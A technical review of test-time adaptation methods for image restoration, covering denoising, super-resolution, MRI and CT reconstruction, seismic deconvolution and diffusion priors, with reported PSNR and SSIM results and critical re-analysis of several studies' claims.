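For camera noise, Ma and colleagues hide more pixels. Before that, they split the photograph into several smaller images by taking pixels at regular intervals. This separates neighbouring pixels, so the noise in adjacent pixels of each small image is less correlated. The program denoises the small images together and puts the pixels back in place.

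Restormer, a network trained on pairs of noisy and clean images with Gaussian noise of σ = 25, scored 33.04 dB on that noise, and the adapted network scored 31.78 dB. On salt-and-pepper noise, Restormer scored 23.63 dB and the adapted network 36.87 dB. Averaged over six noise settings, the adapted network scored 33.30 dB and Restormer 29.73 dB.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise damages few pixels, and a method that predicts pixels from their surroundings is well suited to repairing them. On phone photographs, the adapted network scored 34.43 dB, only 0.75 dB above Deep Image Prior, which uses no pretraining.

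The method can still overfit when the noise is very strong. At σ = 50 on one collection of photographs, the full version scored 26.85 dB and a quicker version scored 27.05 dB, probably because the longer run had begun to reproduce noise.

### Estimating the blur

In super-resolution, ZSSR can train with any blur kernel the user supplies, but the kernel is often unknown. *Blind Super-Resolution Kernel Estimation using an Internal-GAN* (Bell-Kligler, Shocher and Irani, 2019) estimates it from the photograph alone.

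Their method, KernelGAN, relies on patterns that recur at different sizes. An earlier study by Michaeli and Irani had found that the correct kernel is the one that makes patches of the shrunken photograph most similar to patches of the photograph itself. KernelGAN searches for it with two small networks that compete:

1. A generator shrinks crops of the photograph to half size.
2. A discriminator examines patches of 7 by 7 pixels and learns to tell patches of the photograph from patches of the generator's output.
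3. The generator changes its way of shrinking to make the two harder to tell apart.
4. After 3,000 rounds, the program reads the kernel off the generator.

The generator has no nonlinear parts, so its six layers of filters combine into a single 13-by-13-pixel filter, which is the kernel. A single layer could represent the same kernels, but training one worked much less well, and twofold enlargement was 3.8 dB worse. Extra terms in the loss keep the kernel centred and its values summing to 1.

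Bell-Kligler and colleagues tested KernelGAN's estimated kernels on 100 photographs, each blurred with its own random kernel and shrunk. For twofold enlargement, ZSSR scored 29.10 dB when it assumed bicubic shrinking, 30.36 dB with the estimated kernels and 32.44 dB with the true ones. The estimated kernels therefore gave 38% of the improvement that the true kernels gave. For fourfold enlargement they gave 63%, although their gain in decibels was about the same.

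The researchers also supplied kernels to SRMD, a pretrained network that takes the kernel as a second input. This adapts only the kernel to the photograph and leaves SRMD's parameters fixed. With KernelGAN's kernels, SRMD scored 29.57 dB for twofold enlargement. With kernels from Michaeli and Irani's older method, it scored 25.51 dB, more than 3 dB below plain bicubic interpolation, so correcting for the wrong blur can seriously degrade the result.

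Noise also makes KernelGAN fail, because KernelGAN is designed for photographs that have only been blurred and shrunk. In a later test on photographs with Gaussian noise, ZSSR scored 26.79 dB with its default kernel and 21.45 dB with KernelGAN's.

### Changing the input instead of the network

Most pretrained super-resolution networks can't take a downsampling kernel as input. *Correction Filter for Single Image Super-Resolution* (Abu Hussein, Tirer and Giryes, 2020) leaves such a network unchanged and instead filters the photograph to resemble the network's training inputs. The result approximates the photograph that the training kernel, usually bicubic, would have produced.

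Suppose a network was trained on images shrunk by averaging pixels in pairs, and a row of pixels in the full-size image has the values 10, 10, 20, 20, 10, 10, 20, 20 and so on. Pair averaging would give 10, 20, 10, 20. A camera with a wider blur, which weights four neighbouring pixels by 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, gives 12.5, 17.5, 12.5, 17.5 instead. The correction filter keeps the average of 15 and doubles each value's difference from it, which restores 10 and 20.

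The filter doubles any noise in the same alternating pattern, so the method works best on clean inputs. It also can't restore detail that the blur has removed entirely. If the camera gave all four pixels a weight of 1/4, every output would be 15, the same as for a flat grey row, so no filter could recover the original.

When the blur kernel is known, a formula gives the filter. If it's unknown, Abu Hussein and colleagues alternately refine their estimates of the kernel and the enlarged image. The network's parameters don't change, so they don't need to be reset afterwards, and the network keeps what it learned about images in training.

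### Streams of damaged photographs

Real photographs may have noise and JPEG compression damage as well as blur. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Super-Resolution with Second-Order Degradation and Reconstruction* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SRTTA, which uses a small classifier to identify which of these types of damage a photograph has, without measuring the damage exactly. The program then makes several copies of the photograph with more damage of the same types, at random strengths.

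The loss compares features inside the network, taken just before its final layer:

S(θ) = difference(g(y; θ), g(y′; θ)) + α · difference(g(y; θ₀), g(y′; θ))

Here y′ is a copy of the photograph with further damage added, and g gives the features. The first term trains the network to treat the copy like the photograph, in the hope that a network that learns to ignore the added damage will also ignore the original damage. The second term keeps the network close to its pretrained behaviour.

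Deng and colleagues tested SRTTA on twofold enlargement of 100 photographs, each damaged in eight ways. Adaptation raised the average for the pretrained network, a small version of EDSR, from 26.21 to 27.76 dB. The gain was 3.8 dB for Gaussian noise, 0.8 dB for Gaussian blur and 0.5 dB for JPEG damage. On photographs with mixed damage, the average rose from 25.94 to 28.02 dB.

SRTTA adapts a network to a stream of photographs, taking some training steps on each one and carrying the changes over to the next. It resets the network only when the type of damage changes. A "lifelong" version that never resets scored about the same on single types of damage (27.73 dB) and better on mixtures (28.48 dB). Carrying changes over makes sense when the photographs share a fault. Mohan and colleagues had seen this on a small scale, when a network tuned to one scanned document also improved on others. But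 none of SRTTA's scores isolates the effect of adapting to a single photograph.

The method is sensitive to its settings. Without the second term, the features became meaningless and the score fell to 10.24 dB. At α = 0.5 the score was 22.63 dB, worse than with no adaptation, and at α = 1 it was 27.76 dB. Choosing the types of extra damage at random, without the classifier, gave 26.06 dB, slightly below the unadapted network.

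Adaptation also made the network worse on undamaged images, even though the program freezes the half of the network's parameters that matter most to its original task. On five clean test images, the adapted network scored 34.59 dB at the standard setting and 37.75 dB with a smaller α. SRTTA avoids this loss by sending any image that the classifier labels as clean to the original network.

All-in-one restorers have been adapted both to single photographs and to collections of images. *From Controlled Scenarios to Real-World* (2025) matches a photograph's damage to a stored set of damage patterns, then fine-tunes the network on that photograph to correct errors in the match. *DDTNet* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) adapts networks that remove rain, haze and snow, using training pairs made from images in the target collection.

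*Degradation-Consistent Test-Time Adaptation for All-in-One Image Restoration*, presented in 2026, describes DCTTA, a method that adapts a pretrained restorer to a collection of test images. The restorer first produces approximate clean versions of the images. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages, learns how the damaged images differ from these versions and makes new damaged copies. DCTTA trains the restorer to give the same output for each original damaged image and its copy, since both show the same scene. It changes only selected parameters, to preserve the rest of what the restorer learned in pretraining.

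Its best result came from adapting PromptIR, a restorer trained on light rain, to heavy rain. Adaptation raised the score from 15.64 to 20.21 dB, the 4.57 dB gain mentioned earlier. The output remained poor, but the squared error fell by almost two thirds. Without selecting parameters, adaptation lowered the score to 14.24 dB. PromptIR gained 0.37 dB on noise and less than 0.2 dB on two sets of hazy photographs.

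The rain result required the whole test set. Adapting PromptIR to a single rainy photograph with DCTTA raised its score only from 17.65 to 17.67 dB. With 10% of the set the gain was 0.23 dB, and with 20% it was 0.70 dB. A single photograph gives the diffusion model only one approximate pair from which to learn what rain looks like, which is very little information.

Adaptation also lowered PromptIR's score on the light rain it had originally learned to remove, from 36.37 to 31.11 dB. A collection that mixes light and heavy rain would therefore need either sorting before adaptation or a separate copy of the network for each kind of rain.

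## Does adaptation work when part of the image was never measured?

Adapting a network to a single MRI scan usually improves the reconstruction, even though the scan lacks most of the image's frequencies. But the improvement depends on the loss and the network's original training, and some versions of adaptation make the reconstruction much worse.

In a fourfold accelerated MRI scan, each receiver coil records about one frequency for every four pixels. The coils supply some of the missing information because each one picks up the same tissue with a different sensitivity. The rest has to come from a prior. In *Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Learning for MRI Reconstruction* (Yaman, Hosseini and Akçakaya, 2021), a standard method that relies on the coils alone scored 34.5 dB on knee scans, and a trained network scored 40.0 dB.

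Because data consistency barely constrains the missing frequencies, a step that corrects the recorded ones can either improve or spoil the rest.

### Data consistency with a held-out check

Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues tested this in 2022 on the four changes of scan for which they had measured the distribution shift gap. They first altered the original training by adding a data-consistency term to the usual supervised loss:

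L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ( ‖x − h(y; θ)‖₁ / ‖x‖₁ + ‖y − A h(y; θ)‖₁ / ‖y‖₁ )

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and dividing by the size of x or y puts the two errors on the same scale. At test time, the program adjusts the pretrained network to each scan using the data-consistency term alone. As described earlier, it sets aside a random fraction of the recorded frequencies and stops when the error on them starts to rise.

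The network never fits the set-aside frequencies, so they stand in for the ones the scanner skipped. In the example the study plots, the error on the set-aside frequencies closely followed the true error, and adapting past the stopping point reduced image quality. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) recommends the same precaution for any network fitted to a single scan.

Adaptation raised the knee-trained U-Net's SSIM on brain scans from 0.852 to 0.923, slightly above the 0.919 of an unadapted U-Net trained on brains. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues report that their method closes 87% to 99% of the gap across the four changes and takes minutes per slice.

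### How much of the gap closes?

Those percentages compare two adapted networks, one trained on the old kind of scan and one on the new kind. The gap between them can shrink because the first network gets better or because the second gets worse. A stricter test compares the first network with whichever version of the second scored higher, adapted or unadapted. The table gives both figures, the stricter one calculated from the study's SSIM scores.

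| Change of scan | U-Net, as reported | U-Net, stricter test | VarNet, as reported | VarNet, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knees to brains | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| New York knees to Stanford knees | 87% | 90% | 87% | 49% |
| T2 to T1 contrast | 96% | 97% | 93% | 93% |
| Fourfold to twofold acceleration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 96% |

The claim holds in seven of the eight cases. It fails for VarNet on the Stanford scans, where the network trained in New York improved from 0.706 to 0.725. The reference network trained at Stanford scored 0.744 without adaptation and 0.730 with the extra training loss and adaptation. Almost half of the reported reduction in the gap between the two networks therefore came from the reference network's lower score. A hospital with its own training data would get better results from VarNet without adaptation.

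Some of the improvement could also come from the new training loss rather than from adaptation. The "before" scores are from networks trained with the supervised loss alone, and the tables have no scores for networks trained with both losses but not yet adapted. In the study's plotted example, however, most of the improvement came during adaptation.

### Adaptation without the extra training loss

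The extra term matters a great deal. When Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues adapted networks trained only with the supervised loss, SSIM fell in six of the eight cases. On the Stanford scans, it fell from 0.683 to 0.613 for the U-Net and from 0.706 to 0.603 for VarNet. The other two cases, both with the U-Net, improved slightly, from 0.852 to 0.865 on brains and from 0.851 to 0.870 on the new contrast.

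In one example, the supervised network's SSIM dropped steeply during adaptation and then climbed again, much like that of a network starting from random parameters. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues conclude that adaptation discarded what the network had learned in training. When the network was trained with both losses, SSIM rose from the start of adaptation.

Training on knees added about 0.018 to what the scan and the architecture could provide by themselves. The adapted knee-trained U-Net reached 0.923, while an untrained convolutional network fitted to the brain scans alone reached 0.905.

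The architecture matters too. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and has less built-in preference for natural image structure, improved from 0.843 to 0.886 on brains after adaptation. The study reports that this closed 84.5% of the gap to a transformer trained on brains, but it uses that transformer's score after adaptation, which made it worse. Adaptation closed 70% of the gap to its unadapted score of 0.904. The adapted transformer also left visible artefacts.

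Other self-supervised tasks did worse than data consistency:

- A U-Net with a second output network that learned to remove added noise closed none of the knee-to-brain gap. In further tests on brain scans with artificial changes, such as flips, blur and noise, it didn't help either, and sometimes did harm.
- Two U-Nets joined in a loop, one turning poor images into good ones and the other reversing the process, closed 29% of the gap.
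- A version of GainTuning, which adjusts one number per filter, brought no improvement.

A network can learn to remove added noise without learning anything about the frequencies the scanner skipped. Denoising was still a natural task to try, since Sun and colleagues had adapted classifiers with a similar two-output design.

### Predicting some measurements from others

Yaman and colleagues use a loss that is closer to the actual task. Their network is unrolled, meaning it runs ten cycles of correcting the image against the measurements and cleaning it with a small network. For each scan, they reserve 20% of the recorded frequencies for deciding when to stop training. They split the rest at random, feeding 60% of it into the network and using the other 40% as the targets it has to predict. Training uses ten such splits and stops when the error on the reserved group rises. The network then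 reconstructs the image from all the measurements.

Several splits are necessary. With only one, the error on the reserved measurements never clearly rose, and the result kept visible artefacts. The rule worked with ten or more splits, even though the network had more parameters than the scan had measurements.

The method can start from random parameters, in which case it is zero-shot restoration. On 30 knee slices it scored 39.6 dB, against 40.0 dB for a network trained on 300 slices of the same kind. On brain slices it scored 36.9 dB, against 37.4 dB for a trained network. Fitting a network to all the measurements at once, with a stopping point chosen by hand, gave only 32.7 dB on knee slices and 30.6 dB on brain slices.

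Yaman and colleagues also started from pretrained networks and changed the kind of scan. The table shows PSNR in decibels for the unadapted network, adaptation with plain data consistency, and adaptation with the hidden measurements as targets.

| Change from training to test | Unadapted | Plain data consistency | Hidden measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random to regular sampling pattern | 39.2 | 34.1 | 40.1 |
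| Fourfold to sixfold acceleration | 38.3 | 32.7 | 38.3 |
| Different knee contrast | 37.6 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| Different brain contrast | 35.6 | 32.7 | 38.8 |
| Brains to knees | 37.5 | 35.5 | 40.4 |
| Knees to brains | 36.2 | 30.8 | 37.1 |
| None (fat-suppressed knees) | 36.4 | 26.9 | 36.1 |

Plain data consistency made every result worse. These networks had only supervised training, so the table independently supports the warning from the 2022 study. Hiding measurements avoids the problem without changing the original training, probably because the network can't reach a low loss by reproducing frequencies it was given.

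The gains vary. Adaptation barely changed the sixfold scans and slightly lowered the score on fat-suppressed knees. But Yaman and colleagues point out that it also removed most of the horizontal streaks, called banding, from those knee images, which PSNR and SSIM don't reliably detect.

Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues compared the two approaches on 30 brain slices, using similar unrolled networks trained on knees. Their own method raised SSIM from 0.880 to 0.936, and the three-way split raised it from 0.903 to 0.934, so the final image quality was similar.

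The loss can be low even when the reconstruction is poor, depending on which measurements are hidden. In *One Evaluation, Any Operating Point* (2026), a network trained on many knee scans to predict hidden measurements matched its supervised counterpart at fourfold acceleration and trailed it by at most 0.4 dB at 32-fold. When training also optimised which frequencies to record, the recorded frequencies ended up in tight clusters. A hidden frequency surrounded by recorded ones is easy to predict, so the loss was low, but reconstruction was 1.7 to 6.8 dB worse than with a standard pattern.

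Even a good split leaves little data to learn from. According to *Physics-Driven Zero-Shot MRI Reconstruction with Non-local Image Priors* (2026), a network trained on one scan can overfit to its noise or artefacts. The paper's method adds training examples by finding similar patches within the image.

### A repeat with weaker networks

*D2SA* repeated the tests of the four changes in 2025 but reversed two of them, going from Stanford to New York knees and from twofold to fourfold acceleration. Adapting to single slices with the 2022 method raised SSIM in all eight cases. On brains, SSIM rose from 0.625 to 0.859 for the knee-trained U-Net and from 0.799 to 0.878 for VarNet. The unadapted networks had been trained with both losses, which suggests that the extra loss doesn't provide robustness without adaptation at test time.

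These gains start from a very low baseline. On brains, the unadapted U-Net did worse than zero-filling, which sets every missing frequency to zero and scored 0.737. In 2022, a U-Net trained on knees with the supervised loss alone had scored 0.852. The networks trained on matching data also did poorly. The U-Net trained on New York knees scored 0.559 on New York knees, the same as the one trained at Stanford. The repeat therefore confirms that adaptation helps, but it can't confirm how much of the gap adaptation closes because its reference networks are too weak.

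*D2SA* also tested losses that adapt the network to all of a patient's slices together. The loss that hides some of the measurements lowered VarNet's SSIM in three of the four cases, most severely from 0.761 to 0.556 when the acceleration changed. This may not contradict Yaman and colleagues, because the patient-level training ran for 25 passes through the slices with no reserved measurements to determine when to stop. Then adapting to each slice, with measurements reserved for that purpose, raised the 0.556 to 0.803.

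*D2SA* uses a small extra network to learn scales and offsets for each patient, then refines each slice with most of the original layers frozen. On brain images, its best version reached 0.877 with the U-Net and 0.884 with VarNet, only slightly better than adapting to each slice separately.

### Adapting a few hundred numbers

In *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Image Reconstruction Using Self-supervised Adaptive Layers* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and Ji added a linear block after each of the 12 cycles of an unrolled network. They left the network's roughly 790,000 parameters unchanged. Each block has one data-consistency step and two 3-by-3-pixel filters, and together the blocks have 234 adjustable parameters.

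The idea comes from the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, which multiplies each frequency by

signal power / (signal power + noise power)

Suppose the training images have an average power of 4 at some frequency and the noise has a power of 1. The best factor to multiply that frequency by is 0.8. For a test image with a power of 1 there, the best factor is 0.5, so an extra filter that multiplies by 0.625 corrects the mismatch. If the test image's spectrum is fairly close to the training average, a small filter can correct all frequencies at once. The argument is exact only for linear networks.

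For the recorded frequencies, the loss adds fresh noise e′ to the measurement and subtracts the same noise from the target:

‖A h(y + e′; θ) − (y − e′)‖²

If y already contains noise e, the input noise is e + e′ and the target noise is e − e′. Their product averages to the variance of e minus the variance of e′, which is zero when the variances are equal. Copying the input noise then can't lower the loss.

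Zhao and colleagues have no data for the unrecorded part, so there they penalise departures from the pretrained network's reconstruction. Leaving out this penalty lowered reconstruction quality by 0.1 to 0.6 dB. The prior from pretraining still supplies the missing frequencies, and adaptation mostly adjusts what the scan did record.

On noisy brain scans with a quarter of the frequencies measured, adaptation raised PSNR from 30.1 to 33.6 dB. Adjusting all the parameters with the same loss gave 32.3 dB, and adjusting only the gains gave 31.8 dB. The training and test scans came from the same collection, so distribution shift explains little of the 3.5 dB improvement. The small training set of 300 images might explain some of it, but in another experiment, raising the training set from 200 to 800 images improved the unadapted network by only 0.4 dB, while adaptation still added about 2.6 dB.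 Adaptation helped only modestly without measurement noise, so much of the benefit probably came from better denoising of the individual scan.

Zhao and colleagues tested one large shift by pretraining a network on 500 ordinary photographs. It trailed the MRI-trained network by an average of 0.75 dB before adaptation and by 0.50 dB after both had adapted, so only a third of the gap closed by the measure used in the 2022 study. But adaptation helped both networks far more than the choice of training images did, so the adapted photograph-trained network beat the unadapted MRI-trained one by almost 3 dB.

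Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation*, adapted even fewer values. They started from a diffusion model trained on knees and adjusted fewer than 100 values that strengthen or weaken the coarse and fine parts of its internal features. They computed the loss on measurements hidden from the model. At eightfold acceleration, this raised PSNR by 1.2 dB on brains, 2.1 dB on Stanford knees, and 1.6 dB on scans that differed in anatomy, hospital and contrast at once. The gain on familiar knees was only 0.1 dB, so here the benefit did come mainly from correcting a mismatch. Liu and colleagues didn't train networks on the new kinds of scan for comparison, so we don't know how much of the gap adaptation closed.

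### Images that get worse

Adaptation can improve the average result and still make many images worse. Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2026), in *Awaken, Then Scale*, fitted an adjustment to one slice for which they had a complete scan, then reused it unchanged on other people's brain scans. This is not test-time adaptation, because it needs a clean reference, but they do report how many images got worse. With 100,387 adjustable parameters, three ways of adapting a U-Net raised the average PSNR by 0.44 to 0.48 dB but lowered it for 27.5% to 29.3% of the images.

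A short calculation explains how a correction in the right direction can still do harm. Let r be the clean image minus the original output, and d the adapted output minus the original output. Applying a fraction a of the correction reduces the total squared error by

2a · (r · d) − a² · ‖d‖²

With t = (r · d) / ‖d‖², the error falls only if a is less than 2t. The full correction therefore helps when t is above 1/2, and half of it helps when t is above 1/4. Halving the corrections cut the share of U-Net images that got worse to between 13.9% and 15.7% and raised the average gain to between 0.59 and 0.84 dB. For vision transformers, halving also reduced the number of harmed images but lowered the average gain. Nobody can compute t for a new patient, because r requires the clean image.

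For the U-Net, the adjustments that fitted the one slice best tended to help least on other people's slices, unless Wattad and colleagues limited the size of the correction. The 2022 study averages over 100 slices in each test, so its scores could hide similar failures.

### When the physics is wrong

All of these losses depend on a correct operator A. In seismic surveying, engineers often know A only roughly. A truck sends a wave into the ground, and sensors record the echoes from boundaries between layers of rock. Each recording is the pattern of boundaries blurred by the shape of the source wave, and this blur removes fine detail. Engineers estimate that shape to build A, and if the estimate is wrong, data consistency pulls the result towards the wrong picture.

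Guan, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Forward Model Adaptation for Seismic Deconvolution*, adapt the operator and leave the pretrained reconstruction network alone. For each recording they start a small untrained network g, which learns the difference between the assumed operator A₀ and the real one:

y ≈ A₀x + g(x) + noise

The program alternates between improving the estimate of x and updating g to lower

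½‖y − A₀x − g(x)‖² + τ‖g(x)‖²

The penalty τ keeps the correction small. Without it, g could fit the whole recording for almost any picture x, so the measurements would no longer constrain x.

Guan and colleagues trained the reconstruction network on simulated recordings with the correct operator, then tested it with random errors in the operator on Marmousi2, a standard artificial model of underground rock. Correcting the operator made the results more accurate. Even without the correction, the network was more accurate than a U-Net that did not use the physics. On real recordings from Texas, where the true answer is unknown, the researchers judged by eye that the corrected results were cleaner and had fewer artefacts. In Alaska, the corrected results matched borehole measurements more closely than the uncorrected ones did.

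## How is a general image model adapted to one measurement?

Most of the networks described so far learned to undo one kind of degradation, so a new sampling pattern or noise level could hurt them even on familiar images. Researchers can instead train a model on clean images alone and supply the degradation model when a measurement arrives. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

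The left side, p(x | y), is the probability of a clean image x given the measurement y. The operator and the noise determine p(y | x), the probability that x would have produced y. The trained model provides the prior, p(x). A hospital that switches from fourfold to twofold acceleration changes p(y | x) but keeps the same model.

This protects against a changed operator only if the user knows the new one. It doesn't protect against unfamiliar images, because a model trained on knee images still gives the highest probability to images that look like knees.

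### Denoisers

A network that removes Gaussian noise can serve as the image model. Plug-and-play restoration looks for the image x with the lowest value of

‖f(x) − y‖² + β · s(x)

where s(x) is large for implausible images and β sets how much that matters. A standard algorithm alternates between two steps:

x̃ = x − μ · ∇‖f(x) − y‖²

x = the image z with the lowest ½‖z − x̃‖² + μβ · s(z)

The first step moves the image towards the measurement, with step size μ. The second looks for a plausible image close to x̃, as a denoiser does when given x̃. Tirer and colleagues explain that plug-and-play methods therefore replace the second step with a pretrained denoiser. These methods don't need an explicit formula for s, and they use the operator only in the first step.

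Tirer and Giryes (2018), in *Super-Resolution via Image-Adapted Denoising CNNs*, used a version whose first step makes the image fit the measurement exactly:

x̃ = x + A†(y − Ax)

Suppose A averages pixels in pairs, the measured average of one pair is 15, and the current estimate of that pair is (12, 14). The estimate averages 13, so the step adds 2 to both pixels and gives (14, 16). The difference between the two pixels, which the measurement doesn't record, stays the same until the denoiser changes it.

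The program starts from a bicubic enlargement and repeats the two steps 30 times. Each time, it uses one of 25 denoisers, each trained for a different noise level, moving from strong denoising to weak. For twofold enlargement, the assumed noise falls from 24 grey levels to 2.

The program adapts only the last two denoisers, which handle the last five to eight rounds, by training them for 320 steps to remove fresh noise from patches of the test image. Tuning the earlier ones as well takes much longer and doesn't always help much, presumably because they mainly affect coarse detail.

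Tirer and Giryes also tested deblurring when the blur kernel was unknown. They estimated each kernel with an existing method, which also produces a sharpened version of the photograph, and tuned the denoisers on that version. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

| Test images | Enlargement and blur | EDSR+ | ZSSR | Denoisers, not adapted | Denoisers, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set5 | Twofold, bicubic | 38.20 | 37.37 | 37.41 | 37.62 |
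| Set5 | Threefold, known Gaussian | 30.65 | 31.31 | 33.48 | 33.73 |
| Set5 | Twofold, eight unknown kernels | 29.99 | 33.35 | 33.33 | 33.46 |
| Set14 | Twofold, eight unknown kernels | 27.45 | 29.30 | 29.89 | 29.96 |

EDSR+, trained only for bicubic downscaling, performed best on that degradation. With unknown kernels, the unadapted denoisers beat it by 3.3 and 2.4 dB, and adapting them added only 0.13 and 0.07 dB. Nearly all of their advantage came from being able to use an estimated kernel. Adaptation had little mismatch in content to correct, because the training and test images were both ordinary photographs.

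Chandler, Shoushtari and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Distribution Shifts in Plug-and-Play Methods with Test-Time Training*, tried a larger change of content. They trained a denoiser on 400 ordinary photographs and used it to reconstruct ten brain MRI scans. Their method, PnP-TTT, has four steps:

1. Run about 100 plug-and-play rounds, until the image stops changing.
2. Compute the data-consistency loss of the result.
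3. Take a gradient step on the denoiser's parameters.
4. Start again from step 1, up to 50 times, and restore the original parameters before the next scan.

The gradient in step 3 has to account for the denoiser's effect on all 100 rounds. Storing every round would take a lot of memory, but the final image x̄ satisfies x̄ = T(x̄; θ), where T is one complete round. For a single pixel and a single parameter, differentiating both sides gives

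dx̄/dθ = (∂T/∂θ) / (1 − ∂T/∂x̄)

If raising a pixel's value by 1 before a round raises it by 0.9 after that round, the denominator is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A small change to the denoiser then changes the final image ten times as much as it changes the result of a single round. The program can calculate this from the last round alone.

The table gives PSNR in decibels for different shares of the frequencies measured.

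| Share measured | Photograph denoiser | Same, adapted | Denoiser trained on brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.81 | 30.97 | 31.67 |
| 20% | 33.87 | 34.97 | 34.90 |
| 30% | 35.29 | 37.03 | 36.51 |
| 40% | 36.37 | 38.58 | 37.67 |
| 50% | 37.25 | 39.96 | 38.57 |

With 20% or more of the frequencies, the adapted photograph denoiser beat the unadapted denoiser trained on brain scans. With 10%, adaptation made up only a fifth of the difference between the two unadapted denoisers. Chandler and colleagues didn't adapt the brain-trained denoiser, which would probably have improved too. Their scores are the best from each test's 50 steps, and finding the best step requires the clean image. The scores fell once the denoiser overfitted, so a real user would need a rule for when to stop. The scans were simulated without noise, which makes fitting the measurements safer than it would be in a clinic.

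### Generative adversarial networks

Denoisers describe clean images only indirectly. A generative model produces them. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator h turns a short list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into a picture. As in KernelGAN, it learns by competing with a second network. To restore an image, a program can search for the code whose picture best fits the measurement:

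lowest over z of ‖f(h(z; θ)) − y‖²

Tirer and colleagues report that this search tends to fail because the code is much shorter than the image and the generator is unlikely to be able to produce a close match for an arbitrary photograph. Suppose a generator takes one number z and outputs two equal pixels (z, z). If the true pixels are 10 and 20, its closest output is (15, 15), even when the camera has recorded both pixels perfectly.

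The image-adaptive GAN first runs this search, then lowers the same loss further by changing z and the generator's parameters θ together. In the example, the generator could become (z, 2z) and reproduce 10 and 20 exactly. But if the camera had recorded only the average of the two pixels, (15, 15) would already fit, so neither z nor θ would change. Adaptation corrects only errors that affect the measurement, and the rest of the image still depends on the pretrained generator.

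If there is no noise, a final back-projection makes the output match the measurement exactly. Tirer and colleagues show examples of super-resolution and reconstruction from few measurements in which the adapted generator produces visibly better images than both the search over codes and Deep Image Prior.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained on every noise level, from almost none to nearly pure noise. To generate an image, a program starts with random pixels and asks the network for an estimate x̂ of the clean image. It then adds back slightly less noise than before, and repeats until no noise remains. To restore an image instead of inventing one, the program corrects each estimate using the measurement before it adds the noise back:

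x̂′ = x̂ − γ · Aᵀ(Ax̂ − y)

Here Ax̂ − y is the misfit, Aᵀ spreads the misfit over the pixels that contributed to it, and γ is a step size. The procedure closely resembles plug-and-play restoration with a noise level that falls each round.

*ADIR* (Abu-Hussein, Tirer and Giryes, 2022) extends the image-adapted denoiser to diffusion models. One of its two strategies tunes the model on the degraded image y alone. The main weakness of tuning on patches of y is that a badly degraded image contains few clean patterns, so the other strategy searches a large, varied collection for clean images similar to y, adds noise to them and trains the model to remove it. It measures similarity with CLIP, a network that assigns similar lists of numbers to images with similar content. Tirer and colleagues note that even for a blurred photograph, the retrieved images usually contain the same kinds of objects.

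ADIR produced finer detail in fourfold and eightfold enlargements, but that detail comes partly from other people's photographs, so it can look right without matching the actual scene.

Other methods adapt the model using the measurement itself. *Adaptive Diffusion Priors for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2022) describes AdaDiff, which first makes a complete reconstruction with a fast diffusion model, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the data-consistency loss. The adjusted model then produces the final image.

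### Adapting at every sampling step

In *Steerable Conditional Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Medical Image Reconstruction* (2023), Barbano, Denker and colleagues trained a diffusion model on artificial pictures of ellipses and used it to reconstruct an image of a walnut from X-rays taken at 60 angles. The wrong prior caused small ellipses to appear inside the walnut in the reconstructed image.

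Their remedy adapts the model during sampling. At each noise level, the program does the following:

1. Estimate the noise in the current image with the original network, and keep this estimate for step 5.
2. Take a few gradient steps on a small set of added parameters, lowering ‖Ax̂′ − y‖², the misfit of the corrected estimate.
3. Estimate the clean image with the adapted network.
4. Correct this estimate towards the measurement.
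5. Add noise back, using the estimate from step 1, and move to the next level.

The original network supplies the noise in step 5 because tuning a network to fit a measurement could spoil its ability to denoise at other noise levels.

The added parameters are low-rank. Each adapted layer uses W + BCᵀ, where W is its original weight matrix and B and C are thin matrices. If W is 256 × 256, it holds 65,536 numbers, and B and C, with four columns each, hold 2,048 together. C starts at zero, so the adapted network initially gives the same outputs as the original. In these experiments, the added parameters came to between 0.5% and 2.5% of the model's size, which limits how much noise they can fit.

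Barbano and colleagues compared the method with a diffusion model that corrects its estimates in the same way but keeps its parameters fixed. They simulated CT scans with 60 angles and 1% noise. The table gives PSNR in decibels. Its last column shows how much of the distribution shift gap adaptation closed, measured against the unadapted model trained on the same kind of image as the test images.

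| Training images | Test images | Fixed | Adapted | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses | Abdominal CT | 30.82 | 33.98 | 36% |
| Simulated brain PET | Abdominal CT | 29.83 | 34.58 | 49% |
| Abdominal CT | Ellipses | 33.11 | 35.41 | 61% |
| Abdominal CT | Chest CT | 31.20 | 34.21 | no reference |
| Ellipses | Chest CT | 31.80 | 33.42 | no reference |
| Abdominal CT | Abdominal CT | 39.55 | 39.73 | no shift |
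| Ellipses | Ellipses | 36.91 | 36.02 | no shift |

Adaptation improved every mismatched model by 1.6 to 4.8 dB, but the ellipse model remained 5.6 dB behind the model trained on abdominal scans, so adapting to a single scan didn't fully make up for training on the wrong kind of images. On familiar images, adaptation made one model slightly better and the other 0.9 dB worse. Barbano and colleagues had also chosen the method's settings by PSNR on a few separate images with known clean versions, which a user with a new kind of scan wouldn't have.

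In the walnut image, adaptation removed the false ellipses but smoothed away some real detail. The adapted model outperformed the fixed one from 120 angles down to 30, though its results got worse with fewer angles. Barbano and colleagues warn that adaptation may fail when the measurement contains too little information about the image.

The gains in MRI were smaller. Adaptation improved the ellipse model from 24.59 to 26.01 dB on brain scans at eightfold acceleration. Scores changed less when a model switched between knee and brain scans, but adaptation could remove false structures that the fixed model had added.

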